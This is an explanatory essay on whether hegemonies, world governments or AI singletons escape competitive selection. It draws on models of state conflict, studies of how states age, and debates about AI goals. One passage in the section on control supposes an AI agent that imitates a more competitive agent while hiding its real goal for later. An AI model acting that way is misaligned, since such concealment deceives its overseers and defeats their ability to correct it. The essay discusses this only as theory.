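Levine and Modica (2013), in *Conflict, Evolution, Hegemony, and the Power of the State*, modelled societies that fight over land. In the simplest version, two societies divide a fixed number of regions between them. While both hold land, each is as likely to gain a region as to lose one, so the border shifts randomly until one society, the hegemon, holds every region. After that, the only threat to the hegemon comes from outsiders, who live behind a barrier such as a sea or a desert and disrupt both societies equally. The hegemon's chance of losing a region falls exponentially as its strength relative to the outsiders increases.

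Suppose there are ten regions, and each gives either 1.2 units of military strength to the stronger society or 1 unit to the weaker one. For one choice of the model's other settings, the societies spend these shares of the time in each situation in the long run.

| Outsiders' strength | Stronger society rules everything | Weaker society rules everything | Land is divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 19% | 5% |
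| 1.6 | 33% | 14% | 53% |
| 2 | 17% | 8% | 75% |
| 2.4 | 9% | 9% | 82% |

When the outsiders' strength is 1, the stronger society is 128 times less likely to lose a region once it rules everything than while it has a rival. The hegemon's risk of losing any region approaches zero as the outsiders' strength does.

Levine and Modica find that one state ruled China for 72% of the 2,234 years after 221 BCE, compared with 87% of 1,617 years for ancient Egypt and 84% of 1,201 years for Persia. India and post-Roman Europe were mostly divided, which they attribute to stronger outsiders. England, for example, had about 8% as many people as continental Europe, while Mongolia had less than 0.5% as many as China. But the Mongols conquered all of China, and Levine and Modica count the dynasty they founded as a hegemony, so population is a poor measure of how dangerous outsiders are. A regional hegemon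 can also have rivals outside its region, as Persia did for much of the period with Rome.

The society with the most military power wins, but it need not be the best one to live in. In the model, officials build up armed force mainly to collect taxes, and courts and other institutions limit how far they can use it. In one numerical example, a society with very strict limits has no army and produces 100 units. If officials can use half their force to collect taxes, they build up 10 units of force and take 20% in tax, and output falls to 75. If nothing limits them, they take 30% and output falls to 62.5, but they build up only 7.5 units of force because they need less to collect the tax. The society with moderate limits wins the wars, although its producers would be better off with stricter limits unless the army is very useful to them.

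Officials in this model want force for their own benefit, so they would keep taxing people to pay for it after the last rival was gone. Levine and Modica doubted that either the United States or China could overcome the oceans and establish world hegemony.

### Whether world government would rot

Hegemonies in Levine and Modica's model fall through bad luck, and an old one is no more likely to fall than a new one. But Hanson suspects in *Will World Government Rot?* that a world government would decay with age. He adds this risk to the familiar arguments about global governance, which can prevent wars and address global problems but also creates a single point of failure. He thinks the question matters even without a formal world government, because policy-makers are already reluctant to depart from a global consensus on subjects such as finance, medicine and nuclear power.

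Hanson's examples of renewal include biospheres and industries with many firms. Unlike the single firms and empires that he says decay, these are populations whose members die and are replaced. Older firms grow more slowly, but an industry can keep improving because newer firms take over their customers. Hanson adds that innovation drops sharply when very few firms dominate an industry, or when regulators everywhere impose the same strict rules.

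The analogy is therefore more relevant to replacing parts than to outside rivals. Hanson counts the Earth's biosphere among the systems that renew themselves, though it has no known rival. A world government might resemble an industry more than a firm if its provinces and agencies could fail and be replaced.

"Decay" also means different things in his examples. A firm's growth slows with age, but its risk of failing in a given year does not seem to rise, so an old firm may grow slowly without being close to collapse. Ageing software, by contrast, is usually replaced by a new system written from scratch, although programmers can restore some flexibility by reorganising it. Legal codes can also be reorganised. The emperor Justinian had Roman law simplified, and Napoleon later adapted the result.

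Hanson asks whether it would be enough to keep global institutions simple and modular, with few links between their parts. If any of 20 agencies can depend on any other, a reformer has 190 pairs to check for side effects. If the agencies form four groups of five and depend only on others in their own group, there are 40. But someone has to keep the groups separate, and each new link between them may look useful at the time.

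### Do states become more fragile with age?

Marten Scheffer and colleagues tested this on premodern states in *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023). They used a method from research on human ageing that estimates the risk of dying soon after reaching a given age. If states do not age, their risk of ending is the same in year 1 as in year 100. An earlier study of 42 empires had found such a constant risk.

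The new study was much larger, with one database of 324 states that existed between 2000 BC and AD 1800 and another of 291, according to Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024). In both, the risk of ending rose over a state's first two centuries and then stayed roughly constant. By contrast, a person's risk of dying doubles every six or seven years, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023), so hardly anyone lives much beyond 100. A constant risk lets a few states last far longer than the rest. For example, if the yearly risk rose steadily from 0.1% to 0.8% over 200 years and then levelled off, about 41% of states would reach the age of 200 and about 4% would reach 500.

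The levelling off does not prove that old states stop ageing, because persistence selection removes the most fragile states first and could hide further ageing in the rest.

The data also include very different kinds of endings. Some were collapses in which the government and much of the population disappeared, while others only replaced the ruling elite. CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risks, warns users of the larger database that its dates are estimates and that not every ending was a disaster. Constantinople, for instance, fell to crusaders in 1204 and to the Turks in 1453. Some endings left most people better off, because many premodern states were extremely unequal and lived off their subjects.

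The study did not establish why the risk rises. Growing inequality and environmental damage are possible causes. Slower recovery from crises may be one sign of ageing. The Pueblo farmers of what is now the American Southwest went through crises around AD 700, 890, 1145 and 1285, and took longer to recover each time.

Most of these states had rivals, and some were conquered. So outside competition did not stop individual states from aging, though it may have helped to replace the aging ones. The figures cannot show whether a state without rivals would age faster. It might even last longer in bad condition, since nobody could conquer it.

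A computer model of states in Europe, Asia and Africa suggests that a lack of rivals may not save a large state. In *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states*, about 30% of states collapse from within, because the upper class outgrows the positions available to it, and neighbours annex the rest. The largest empires have few neighbours strong enough to invade, yet every one of them collapses from within, and they do not last especially long. However, the model assumes that this cause of collapse applies to all agrarian states. A modern state, or one run by AI, might not have the same weakness.

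### The work a sole power cannot avoid

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong in April 2026, argues that even a single power with no rivals remains under selection pressure. It mainly disputes the idea that an extremely intelligent AI could keep almost any goal, however trivial, such as wanting only to make as many paperclips as possible. The essay accepts that such a mind could exist and that intelligence does not lead to human morality, but argues that competition would favour AIs that value greater intelligence for its own sake. A paperclip maker would have to keep working out what still counted as a paperclip as its understanding of physics changed, and an AI without that burden might overtake it.

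The author considers singletons the strongest objection, because a paperclip maker might defeat everyone else before the burden mattered. The author replies that a sole power would still have to repair itself, watch for anything new, control its descendants and prepare for threats it does not fully understand. In a later exchange with a reader, the author argued that such a power must either keep becoming more intelligent or stagnate and break up, after which selection would resume among its parts.

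This argument tends to treat testing whether a system can survive as the same thing as selection among different systems. Suppose a large asteroid is heading for Earth. A world government passes a test if it deflects the asteroid. If it fails, it may disappear, but no better government takes its place. Selection would require several governments that differed in their ability to deflect asteroids, with the better ones surviving or being copied.

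The asteroid also tests a power's actions, not its motives. An AI that wants paperclips has as much reason to deflect it as one that loves knowledge, since both would lose everything in the impact. A small disadvantage becomes decisive only when there are rivals. If two AIs start out equal and the paperclip maker falls behind by 0.1% a year, it holds less than 1% of their combined resources after 5,000 years. Without a rival, the same AI would only grow a little more slowly.

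A singleton can still change its methods when it faces a threat. It could notice an approaching asteroid, compare possible defences and build the best one. Such planning can work without rivals, but only if the singleton sees the danger in time and survives any mistakes.

### Selection among the parts

Pressure on a singleton's goals could also come from inside. Anthony Berglas argues in *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis* that an AI would consist of many components that could be replaced separately. If a better program for proving theorems appeared, the AI would switch to it and the old one would in effect die. He expects existence to become the only goal that lasts, and compares any other goal to a pencil balanced on its point, which some slight disturbance will eventually knock over.

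But the theorem prover in this example spreads because it proves theorems well by standards the AI sets. This is closer to selective breeding than to natural selection, and it need not change the AI's overall goal. The danger comes from parts that gain resources or copy themselves regardless of that goal, as cancer cells do. A singleton would need to police such parts. If it also kept correcting errors in its goal, small errors would be less likely to grow into large ones.

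A reader of the LessWrong essay suggested that becoming a stable singleton might not be very hard. The reader argued that the largest organisations seem to have controlled a growing share of the world's resources over time, and that a singleton might be firmly established before it expanded into space, where it would find fairly similar surroundings everywhere. The author replied that Rome, the Mongol Khanate and the British Empire had each dominated a smaller world, and that none had escaped selection.

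These examples are weak evidence about a true singleton because all three empires had powerful outside rivals, but they do suggest that distant parts are hard to hold together. By the essay's own account, its conclusion would be much less comforting if a singleton locked in a narrow goal before selection had time to act.

### Control in place of selection

Others think a singleton's main advantage would be its ability to stop selection. In a 2004 essay on the future of human evolution, Bostrom argued that unrestrained competition might favour beings that did nothing but work, or that were not conscious. He thought only a singleton could keep evolution under deliberate control.

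Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, uses the term "evolutionary future" for a world that competition has pushed in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. The spread of farming is a past example. Farmers displaced hunter-gatherers because they could feed more people from the same land, even though early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease. Nobody could choose between the two ways of life for humanity as a whole.

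According to Assadi, three conditions could prevent such a future. A world government could ban practices that people dislike but bring a competitive advantage. Independent states could agree to restrain themselves, as the fishers of Alanya in Turkey did when they drew lots for fishing spots, moved along by one spot each day and enforced the rota themselves. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that each community could ignore its rivals.

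If an evolutionary future is inevitable when all three of these conditions fail, its probability is at least the probability that they all fail. Suppose someone gives world government a 50% chance, agreement between states a 30% chance if there is no world government, and strong defence a 20% chance if both of the others fail. The chance of an evolutionary future is then at least 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.8, or 28%. It could be higher, because a world government might not use its power to control competition or might not last.

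Assadi draws on work by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman to explain how AI could make control last. Human rulers die, and their successors often want something else, but AI systems don't have to age. Error-correcting copying could preserve their goals in detail, and if the goals changed anyway, someone could restore an earlier version. A power could also keep the same goal while changing its methods. For instance, it could always aim to keep a lake's fish alive but adjust the fishing quota whenever the lake changed.

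A singleton would still have to be extraordinarily reliable to preserve a goal for very long periods. For it to have an even chance of lasting a million years, its risk of breaking down could average no more than about 0.7 in a million per year. Assadi points out that a world government that lasted that long would have ruled for only a tiny fraction of the time before the Earth stops supporting life. If it then split into competing states, selection could still shape most of the future.

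Control also becomes harder when a power designs its own successors. An agent that cares about something other than growth can imitate a more competitive agent now and pursue its real goal later, but this works only if its future self and successors still share that goal. Checking this takes time, so agents that don't mind what their successors value can expand faster.

The same problem could arise between departments of a world government. Suppose one department tests every new AI thoroughly and grows by 10% a year, while another skips the tests and grows by 12%. If they start equal, the careless department is about two and a half times the size of the careful one after 50 years. The centre could prevent this by deciding every budget itself instead of letting departments keep what they gain, but it would then have to know which departments had skipped the tests.

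Assadi and Hanson largely agree that a strong central power could weaken selection. Assadi sees this as a chance for people to choose their future, whereas Hanson worries that without selection their choices will gradually stop working. Levine and Modica's model partly supports both, because in it competition between states produces institutions that win wars but also raises taxes and lowers welfare.

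### Competition inside a world government

A world government might get some of the benefits of rivalry by organising competition among its own parts. Assadi does not count competition as an evolutionary future if someone set it up for a purpose, as when businesses compete for customers or politicians for votes. Hanson notes in *Dangers of Competent Governance* that governments often use competition on a smaller scale.

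For example, a world government could let 100 provinces choose their own schools, taxes and family policies. Every ten years, the ten least successful provinces would have to adopt the policies of the ten most successful. The policies would then vary, pass from one province to another and differ in success, which would meet Lewontin's three conditions for selection. No province would have to conquer another, and the world government would not need an outside rival.

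Variety among provinces would also limit the damage from mistakes. Suppose each of 20 provinces has a 10% chance per century of a failed food supply but can recover with help from the others. If the failures are independent, the chance that all 20 fail in the same century is one in 100 billion billion. If every province relies on the same crops and rules, that chance could be as high as 10%. One reader of Hanson's post on rot similarly suggested that a world government should handle planet-wide threats, guarantee human rights and leave nearly everything else to smaller units.

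Such a contest would not compare the central government with an alternative, because all the provinces would be under it. Nor would it reward a province for a sacrifice that benefited the whole world equally. The provinces would also need enough independence to try policies that the centre disliked, and provinces with that much independence might try to leave. If the centre stepped in whenever provinces tried such policies, their policies would soon become similar.

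The result would depend above all on how the government measured success. If it ranked provinces by tax revenue, policies that raised revenue would spread even if they ruined people's health. In Pilgrim and colleagues' market for AI agents, a change in the payment rules made selection favour wrong answers over right ones. Independent states are selected by whether they survive, so no one has to choose a measure. A government could try to copy this by ranking provinces on how well they coped with emergencies, but it would have to decide which emergencies to count, and some dangers take centuries to appear.

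Hanson invented "futarchy", a proposed system of government in which people would vote on the outcomes they want and betting markets would predict which policies are most likely to bring them about. He hopes it would make governments far more competent and could be used to counter cultural drift. If the markets worked, a government could compare policies before trying them, without waiting for a province to fail. But Hanson admits that most societies may choose goals that have nothing to do with their own survival.

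Hanson expects societies to differ more as governance improves. Those that used better governance to promote survival could recover from cultural drift, while the others would decline faster. He thinks this variation would be highly adaptive in the long run, though the transition could be painful. A world government would have only one set of goals, and if it chose badly, there would be no better-governed society to copy or to take its place.
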